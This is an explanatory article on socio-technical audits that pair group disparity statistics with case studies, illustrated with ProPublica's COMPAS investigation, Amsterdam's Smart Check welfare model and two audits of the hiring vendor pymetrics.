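# Socio-technical audits that combine group disparity statistics with case studies

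## What is a socio-technical audit, and where did the idea come from?

A socio-technical audit examines an automated system together with the people and organisations that use it or are subject to it, and the rules around it. Governments use such systems to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud, employers use them to sort job applications, and police forces use them to match faces in a crowd. One form of the audit uses statistics to compare how a system treats different groups, then follows some of the affected people through the process with interviews, case files and internal documents.

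Maria is 52, cleans offices and receives a housing benefit. The benefits agency uses software that gives every claim a fraud score. Her score is among the highest, largely because she has moved house three times in two years and her earnings vary from month to month. A caseworker opens an investigation and suspends her payments. The agency's letter gives her ten days to send a year of bank statements, without giving a reason for the check. She borrows from her sister to pay the rent. Four months later the agency finds nothing wrong and restores the benefit.

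A table of error rates would count Maria as one false alarm among women aged 46 to 55. With enough such cases, an auditor could work out whether the software flags innocent women of that age more often than innocent men, which neither Maria nor her caseworker could know. But the table would omit the debt, the ten-day deadline and the caseworker's decision to stop the money before checking anything. The suspension caused most of the harm, and the agency could end that practice without changing the software.

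Maria's case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. "Women aged 46 to 55" is a *subgroup*, a set of people who share one or more characteristics. A *disparity* is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whatever its cause, so it does not by itself imply wrongdoing. Age, sex, ethnicity and disability are *protected characteristics*, traits on which discrimination law restricts unequal treatment. Software that never receives a claimant's ethnicity may still rely on a *proxy*, a seemingly neutral variable that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. If people from one ethnic minority move house far more often than everyone else, a count of past addresses is a proxy for ethnicity. The *decision chain* is the sequence of automated and human steps from entry into a process to its final outcome. Maria's runs from her application through the score, the investigation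 and the suspension to the restored payment. A *case study* is a close examination of one or a few instances, using several kinds of evidence, to learn how something happened.

The word "audit" is used loosely. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, gives a common definition, in which an audit systematically assesses the harm an algorithmic system may do to the rights and interests of the people it affects, and looks for the features or situations that cause it. The idea grew out of an older, narrower one in social science.

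### From housing tests to algorithm audits

In the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment that tests for discrimination. Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* that researchers use these experiments because in surveys and interviews, people tend to give answers that make them look good.

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the method to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to document race relations. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, using evidence of discrimination. In "community self-surveys", residents organised the study and did the interviewing, with training from researchers. Some groups then met the organisations they had tested to discuss the results.

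In housing, the technique was paired testing, in which two equally qualified home-seekers from different groups approach the same agent and researchers compare how the agent treats each one. Oh and Yinger also date this technique to partnerships of the 1950s that included scholars. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large audits of this kind, still with community groups and local researchers. These audits found discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

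Then the partnerships faded. They were expensive, and universities gave scholars little credit for them. Social scientists were also adopting stricter statistical standards, and even well-matched live testers always differ in ways nobody can measure. Researchers moved to the correspondence study, in which they send employers or landlords fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, usually a name. A handful of researchers could run one without the network of volunteers that live testing had required. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, and the résumés that signalled a Black applicant drew markedly fewer replies.

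Vecchione and colleagues, who draw heavily on an earlier history by Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick, think audits lost something as they became more rigorous. Correspondence studies have no role for testers from the community. They also produce few stories, because no real person is rejected, whereas the in-person audits had produced "both stories and statistics". Many newer designs send the contrasting applications to different employers, which gives a good estimate of discrimination across a labour market but doesn't identify who is responsible. Cherry and Bendick call this "villainy without villains". Most of the experiments also stop early in the hiring process. One review collected more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer.

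Algorithm audits inherited some of these methods. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 articles and found 62 that counted as algorithm audits, on subjects from search engines to advertising. Some use "sock puppets", programs that pose as users, much as earlier audits used fictitious résumés. But an algorithm audit usually examines one identifiable system, so any fault it finds can be attributed to that system. Most auditors who look for discrimination have also stopped using matched pairs, because many algorithms never receive a person's race or sex, so the auditors can't vary it. They instead compare outcomes for real groups, which doesn't establish what explains any difference.

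Individual stories have also returned as evidence. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple had access to the same assets. Others reported similar experiences, and the complaints led New York's financial regulator to open an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple. Without systematic sampling, the complaints could not establish a pattern.

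### ProPublica's numbers and portraits

The American newsroom ProPublica combined group disparity statistics with case studies in *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016. The article examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing further crimes. The reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched court records for new charges in the following two years.

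The companion article on method, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reports that 805 of 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants low risk. The racial gap remained after the reporters adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis. It could point out that medium and high scores were correct about equally often for both groups (63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones), but this measure of fairness conflicts with ProPublica's comparison of error rates.

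COMPAS scores drew on 137 questions about such things as a parent's imprisonment or friends' drug use, but none about race. Tim Brennan, the Northpointe co-founder who built the tool, described the proxy problem when he told the reporters that a score loses accuracy if it omits items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness.

ProPublica presented individual cases alongside the table. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when the owner's mother ran outside. She had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He stole $86.35 worth of tools and received a score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight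 years for another theft. Because ProPublica chose such pairs for their contrast, only the table can show how common the error is.

The cases are more informative when they show how a score affected a judge's decision, which error rates cannot establish. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, with a recommended year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, after Brennan had testified that he did not design the software for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score. Borden's case is weaker evidence of a score's influence. A Florida judge raised her bond from a recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail, but he could not recall whether the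 score had played any part.

The statistics in *Machine Bias* came from Florida, but its clearest evidence that a score had changed someone's punishment came from Wisconsin. Presenting the numbers and cases together made each more persuasive, but the article did not show whether the racial gap it measured affected judges' decisions in Broward County.

### Why the model alone is too small a unit

Three years later, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, gave a theoretical reason for examining more than the software. Computer scientists work by abstraction, treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this approach fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, of which a model is only one component.

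"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five "traps". The most important for auditors is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a risk tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for one group but release 10 of the 30 in the other. The courts then detain 30% of one group and 20% of the other, and an auditor who tests only the tool will miss the difference.

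The ripple effect trap is the failure to notice that a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. For example, a judge who sees scores every day may start to defer to them, or may come to resent and ignore them. Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one setting to another, even between court districts, as though local concerns were the same. The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture fairness, which in law often depends on procedure. An employer who dismisses a worker because of race breaks the law, even if dismissing the same worker for another reason would have been legal. The solutionism trap is the failure to ask whether the job needs software at all.

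The errors a system makes can depend heavily on how people use it. Vecchione and colleagues describe a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, while Amazon recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. More thorough testing of the software could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which setting the police would actually use.

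One difficulty is that the argument has no obvious stopping point, since every court sits inside a larger society. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everyone would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. Their paper does not measure how much a model-only test misses. A later audit of a public employment agency, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), measures this using records from the whole recruitment process.

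### Three meanings of the term

Researchers who accept that argument have built quite different things under the name "socio-technical audit".

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) define a socio-technical audit as a pair of experiments, in which researchers vary an algorithm's inputs to see how its outputs change, and vary what it shows people to see how they respond. They tested the idea on targeted advertising, using a browser extension and 244 paid participants in the United States. The extension recorded everyone's advertisements for a week. For a second week, it paired participants at random and showed each one the advertisements meant for the other. Average interest in the advertisements fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, so targeting works to some degree, and the drop appeared somewhat larger among women, non-binary people and people who were not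 white. But interest in the partner's advertisements rose by about 17% after a week of seeing them, which led Lam and colleagues to suspect that familiarity accounts for much of targeting's success. The evidence for this rise is weaker than for the fall, because it comes from a follow-up comparison, and the week of the study made no significant difference to interest in the main statistical model.

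This design requires auditors to be free to change what people experience. Lam and colleagues point out that the journalists who examined COMPAS could not have made judges use different algorithms when ruling on real defendants. Similarly, no one could suspend housing benefits at random to see what happens to the tenants.

In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) use the term to mean a scorecard that outsiders can use to assess how police in England and Wales deploy facial recognition. They compiled its questions from legislation, court rulings, official guidance and existing research, with feedback from more than 30 people in academia, government, civil society and policing. Its four sections cover compliance with the law, the reliability of the technology, its effect on police decisions, and expertise and oversight. They applied it to live facial recognition trials by South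 Wales Police (2017 to 2019) and London's Metropolitan Police (2016 to 2019), and to a South Wales phone app trial that ended in March 2022, and found that all three failed.

Radiya-Dixit gave some of the reasons at the launch, in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022). South Wales Police had used the cameras at a peaceful protest, and its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The Metropolitan Police had tested its software for racial and gender bias but did not publish the results. It also published no demographic data on arrests resulting from its use of facial recognition. The scorecard can therefore establish that the public had no way to check for discrimination, which is a serious finding, but it cannot provide the missing disparity statistics.

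Later official tests supplied some of the missing information. In its 2023 response to them, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that the Metropolitan Police's ten trial deployments had used a match threshold of 0.55, at which the tests implied worse performance for Black people than for white people. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), has since turned to an audit of facial recognition at South Wales Police and Gwent Police.

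The remaining meaning, used from here on, is an audit that combines disparity statistics with qualitative work on the people and institutions involved. In Maria's case, the auditor would calculate how often the agency flags innocent claimants in each subgroup. The auditor would then use case files and interviews with claimants and caseworkers to learn how a flag leads to a suspended payment, and who decides. The interviews can also suggest what else to measure. If several claimants describe losing their money before anyone had checked their papers, the auditor can count how often that happens, and to whom.

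## How is a disparity between groups measured?

To find out how often a system flags innocent people, an auditor needs to know whether the system flagged each person and whether that person has the trait it is meant to detect. Together these facts give four possible outcomes. A *true positive* is a correct flag, and a *false positive* is a flag on someone without the trait, such as Maria. In a *false negative*, the system doesn't flag someone who has the trait, and in a *true negative*, it doesn't flag someone who lacks it. Statisticians call a table of the four counts a *confusion matrix*. An auditor fills in one for each group and compares the tables.

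The city of Amsterdam produced such matrices for Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for closer review. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through a public records request in 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the newsroom's tests on the real data and returned totals, and the reporters had to rely on the city's calculations. The totals largely matched the city's internal reports, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

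Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if the score exceeded 0.56. The designers left out nationality, sex and age, but they knew other variables could act as proxies for them.

### One model, several answers

The table shows the usual measures applied to the original version of Smart Check. TP, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives in a group.

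| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | FP / whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The *disparate impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. With Dutch applicants as the reference, it is 53.04 / 34.58, or 1.53, so the model flagged non-Dutch applicants about one and a half times as often.

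The last three rows each divide the number of wrongly flagged people by a different total. The false positive share divides by everyone in the group, so it measures how much of the whole group was wrongly flagged. The false positive rate divides by the people who did nothing to warrant a check. Among these people, 44% of non-Dutch applicants were flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate divides by everyone flagged. This rate was higher for the Dutch group, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

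An auditor can also calculate each group's base rate from these figures. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of innocent Dutch applicants, so 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, of Dutch applicants were innocent and the base rate was about 47%. The same division for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) gives 40% innocent and a base rate of about 60%. With the base rates, the auditor can rebuild both confusion matrices, shown here per 1,000 applicants in each group.

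| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (true positives) | 209 | 353 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 261 | 244 |
| Rightly left alone (true negatives) | 393 | 226 |

The model wrongly flagged 177 of the 403 innocent non-Dutch applicants and 137 of the 530 innocent Dutch applicants, so the gap in false positive rates is large. But it also correctly flagged many more non-Dutch applicants, which made their false discovery rate lower than the Dutch one. The matrices also give the *false negative rate*, the share of people with the trait whom the system misses, which was about 56% for Dutch applicants and 41% for non-Dutch applicants. This difference favoured Dutch applicants, since those whose files warranted a check were more likely to avoid one.

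The measures also differ in the information they require. An auditor can calculate a selection rate with only a count of flags. For the false positive share and false discovery rate, someone must check the flagged cases. For the false positive rate, the auditor must also know how many unflagged people were innocent, and agencies seldom investigate people they have no reason to suspect.

### The four-fifths benchmark

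The best-known benchmark for deciding when a disparity is large enough to act on comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this *four-fifths rule*, a hiring process shows evidence of adverse impact if it selects members of a protected group less than 80% as often as members of the group it selects most. If an employer shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that researchers have since adopted the benchmark as a convention well beyond employment.

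The rule assumes that people want to be selected, as they do in hiring. An auditor has to reverse it for a fraud check, where people want to avoid selection. The auditor can compare the shares of people not flagged, which for Smart Check were 46.96% of non-Dutch and 65.42% of Dutch applicants, a ratio of 0.72. The auditor can also divide the lower flagging rate by the higher one, which gives 0.65. Smart Check fails either way, but the two ratios can differ widely when flags are rare. If a system flags 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.50, while the ratio of people not flagged is 0.98. Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so for a real welfare office the choice of ratio could determine whether a doubled risk of investigation passes the test.

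In either form, the benchmark uses only selection rates. It does not account for how many people in each group have the trait or how many flags are wrong. In a small group, chance alone can push a ratio below 0.80.

### What the impossibility result rules out

A better design could not have removed every gap in the table while the groups' base rates differed. Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using a formula that links the measures. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let FPR, FDR and FNR be its false positive, false discovery and false negative rates.

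1. The system catches a share (1 − FNR) of the people with the trait, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group.
2. For every correct flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones. Multiplying by this number gives the wrong flags as a share of the group.
3. Dividing by the share of people without the trait, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

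Suppose two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same false negative rate. The second and third factors are then the same for both groups, but p / (1 − p) is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must be higher.

For example, groups A and B might each have 100 people, with 50 true cases in A and 30 in B. A system finds 60% of the cases in each group, and one in three of its flags in each group is wrong. In group A it makes 30 correct flags and 15 wrong ones, so it flags 30% of the 50 innocent people. In group B it makes 18 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so it flags 13% of the 70 innocent people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same base rates for a simulated risk score, and the gap in error rates persists at every cut-off for a flag. Giving each group its own cut-off can equalise the error rates, but then a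 flag no longer means the same thing in both groups.

If two groups have different base rates, and a system flags some people correctly and others wrongly, then its false discovery, false positive and false negative rates cannot all be equal across the groups. People often shorten the second condition to "imperfect prediction", which is slightly too broad. A system that misses half the cases in each group but never flags anyone wrongly is imperfect, yet all three rates are equal across the groups.

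Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about three conditions for scores. The score must be *calibrated* within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% have the trait. The average score of people with the trait must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people without it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing an algorithm with caseworkers doesn't avoid the conflict.

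The result explains much of the dispute over COMPAS that followed ProPublica's investigation. In the Florida data, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Since a high score was correct about equally often for both groups, the groups' error rates had to differ. According to a summary in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together when base rates differ.

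Reducing bias by one definition need not increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports drew the stronger conclusion from Amsterdam's experience that it "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Suppose better information lets the system in the example find 80% of the cases in each group, with only one flag in nine wrong. It now makes 40 correct flags and 5 wrong ones in group A, and 24 correct flags and 3 wrong ones in group B. The false positive rates fall to 10% and 4%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 percentage points to 6. No other gap widens, because the false discovery and false negative rates remain equal across the groups and the selection rates are still 45% and 27%.

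*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) turns this into a general result for yes-or-no outcomes. The result applies to a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, and covers two kinds of disparity between groups: differences in score among people with the same outcome, and differences in outcome among people with the same score. With suitable weights, the two add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by a term for how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. A more accurate score therefore has a smaller total. If accuracy stays the same, a designer can only exchange one kind of disparity for the other, and an adjustment that reduces accuracy makes the total larger. Disparities in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that nobody is badly treated.

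When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods tended to reduce one disparity while increasing another, and the total grew. The remark by Lighthouse Reports therefore accurately describes what often happens when designers adjust an existing model without giving it better information, but it is not a mathematical law.

The theorem also does not imply that the remaining gaps must be large. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values (the share of flags that are correct) were nearly equal across groups. They found many when they allowed small differences, even when base rates differed moderately, and confirmed the finding on five real datasets. They suggest that differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable in some settings. These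 margins are generous for a welfare office, where a five-point gap in false positive rates would mean 50 extra wrongful flags for every 1,000 innocent people in the disadvantaged group.

### Who decided that a flag was correct

In Amsterdam, city staff judged which applications were "investigation-worthy", but the calculations so far have treated those judgements as facts. The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and used their outcomes as the correct answers, or *labels*. It admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with the files of one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias. An error rate based on those labels would count the caseworkers' mistakes as correct answers. Researchers call this problem *label bias*.

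In the extreme case, label bias makes a discriminatory system look error-free. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 30 applications with a real problem. Caseworkers identify all 30 in each group, but in the second they also wrongly label 10 harmless applications as suspicious. A model that reproduces these labels exactly will flag 30 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Its recorded false positive rate, false discovery rate and false positive share will all be zero, although it has wrongly flagged 10 people. Only the selection rates, which don't depend on the labels, will differ between the groups.

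The same problem could change how Amsterdam's figures are read. Suppose, for illustration, that the true base rate for non-Dutch applicants was 47%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Staff would then have wrongly labelled about 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants as investigation-worthy. If the model flagged them as often as others with that label, about 75 of its "correct" flags would be wrong. The non-Dutch false discovery rate would rise from 33% to about 48%, above the Dutch figure of 40%, and non-Dutch applicants would be worse off on every measure in the first table. The published figures contain no evidence that staff made errors on this scale, but a confusion matrix could not rule them out.

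There are two other reasons not to read 47% and 60% as rates of fraud. An application could be labeled investigation-worthy because of a mistake in the paperwork. And more than half the cases in the training data carried that label, because the city had drawn the data from applications that someone had already chosen to investigate.

Adjusting the data until the base rates match does not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. Conventional measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study. Elzayn and Goldin also concede that their measures can miss unfairness caused by wrong labels.

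### What Amsterdam chose

Since no model could satisfy every measure, Amsterdam had to decide which one mattered most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests starting with the consequences of an error. If a court may detain people based on a score, equal false positive rates matter, because each false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads only to further checks, missed cases may matter more.

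Smart Check flagged applications for possible investigation, but employees decided whether to reject them, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. An enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated it and advised an employee of the income department, who made the decision. But an investigation could delay payments that applicants needed, and investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

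With those harms in mind, the city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the burden of wrongful investigation would fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. When base rates differ, however, equal false positive shares leave innocent people in some groups more likely to be flagged than in others. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was innocent by the city's labels.

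The people the system would screen objected to more than its error rates. In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes the council's March 2022 letter, which said the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The council argued that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

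According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and criticised the city for using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, but the city went ahead with the screening. The changes addressed the part of the criticism that a bias test can measure. The council's objection to the screening itself would have applied even if the test had found no disparities between groups.

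The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

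The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city could not have known from the model's bias alone whether the model would make things better or worse for any given group. The comparison still depended on staff judgements of which flags were correct, so any prejudice in those judgements would affect the results for both the model and the caseworkers.

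To correct the model, the developers *reweighted* its training data. They gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for applicants who were not investigation-worthy. This weakened the link between nationality and investigation-worthiness in the data. In tests, the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that merited scrutiny. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a comparison the city had not examined.

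### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the aim had been to reduce them, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of caseworkers had been.

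Lighthouse Reports attributes the surplus of flags to a cut-off that was too low for the real population, since the training data had contained far more cases worth investigating. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reporters found no clear cause for the reversal of the bias. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain for this period. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to the newsroom's account of its methods, the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare bias between the two.

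The city's own summary is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the matrices and code for others to check, while the city's summary gives no figures. "Inconclusive" may still reasonably describe the cause of the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, likewise told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

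De Koning and others on the project wanted about another year to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, though the city had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised, and told reporters that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

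## Which groups should be compared, and what do averages hide?

Amsterdam did not compare full-time parents with other applicants, so it missed a gap in Smart Check's errors that affected them. An auditor has to decide which people to treat as a group and which decisions to count together. The figures could cover every decision a vendor's software makes, all the jobs at one employer, or a single job. Research on the American hiring vendor pymetrics shows how much these choices can change an audit's verdict.

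### Two studies of one hiring vendor

pymetrics screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. To build a model for a job, the company has at least 50 of the client's employees in that role play the games, then trains the model to tell their play from that of other people in its database. Applicants play the same games, and the model labels each one "recommend" or "do not recommend". The employer makes the final decision, but a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so someone without a recommendation has little chance of reaching a human reader.

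In summer 2020 a university team checked whether pymetrics kept its promise to release only models that satisfy the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit. Under the contract, which Northeastern University has published, pymetrics paid the team $104,465 in three instalments, all before the team delivered its results, so that payment could not depend on them. The company could not edit the findings, but it had 30 days before publication to see them and start fixing any problems. The lead auditor also agreed not to work for a competitor, according to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but according to the paper they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

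The auditors agreed with pymetrics beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, the racial and gender categories, or the company's decision to test models for bias only after training them. They also agreed not to test combined groups such as Black women. The company had been interested in these groups, but US regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet an unofficial standard might have exposed it to lawsuits.

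Within those limits, the auditors read the code from seven completed client projects and the full data for one of them. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by corrupting the training data, and failed. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model, but the auditors considered a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit".

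In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to real applicants. They used records from pymetrics of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto publication, and the published data agreement does not provide for any payment.

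Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate was 0.90 times the highest, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers also analysed the positions separately. They counted adverse impact only where a ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They found it against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). The 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and the 47 received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications.

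Those last two figures are shares of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%, but both Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* and the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, attach the lower figure to people. If the affected positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most-recommended racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or about 7% of the total, so the software did not turn down a quarter of Black applicants because of their race.

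### How pooling hides a gap

A gap can disappear from an average when another gap offsets it. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The software recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, it recommends 110 of the 200 applications from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1, although the ratio for the finance job is 0.50.

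Stanford HAI explains the pymetrics result with a similar example, but averaging can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and the software recommends 60 white applicants for every job. It recommends 57 Black applicants for each of nine jobs but only 40 for the tenth, where the ratio is 0.67. Over all ten jobs, the ratio is 0.92. Dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result, because only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

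Combining race with sex changes the figures again. Positions with adverse impact received 43.8% of applications from Black women and 35.4% from Black men, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. This increase does not by itself show a compounded disadvantage, because the figure rose for both sexes and part of the rise comes from the method. The four-fifths rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Splitting every racial group by sex creates more groups, so the highest rate tends to rise and the other groups' ratios tend to fall. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the combined groups show much the same disparities as race alone.

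### Why both verdicts can be right

The 2026 study does not prove that the 2020 auditors made a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues criticise pooling in response to an analysis by pymetrics's own researchers. Wilson and colleagues looked at individual models, so pooling doesn't explain their more favourable verdict.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies covered different people. pymetrics tests each new model before anyone uses it to screen applicants. The test set consists of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each group. If the Black applicants for a particular job play differently from the Black players in the test set, a model that passed the test can still fail in use. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk. They noted that the company said it re-tested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but their audit did not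 cover those re-tests.

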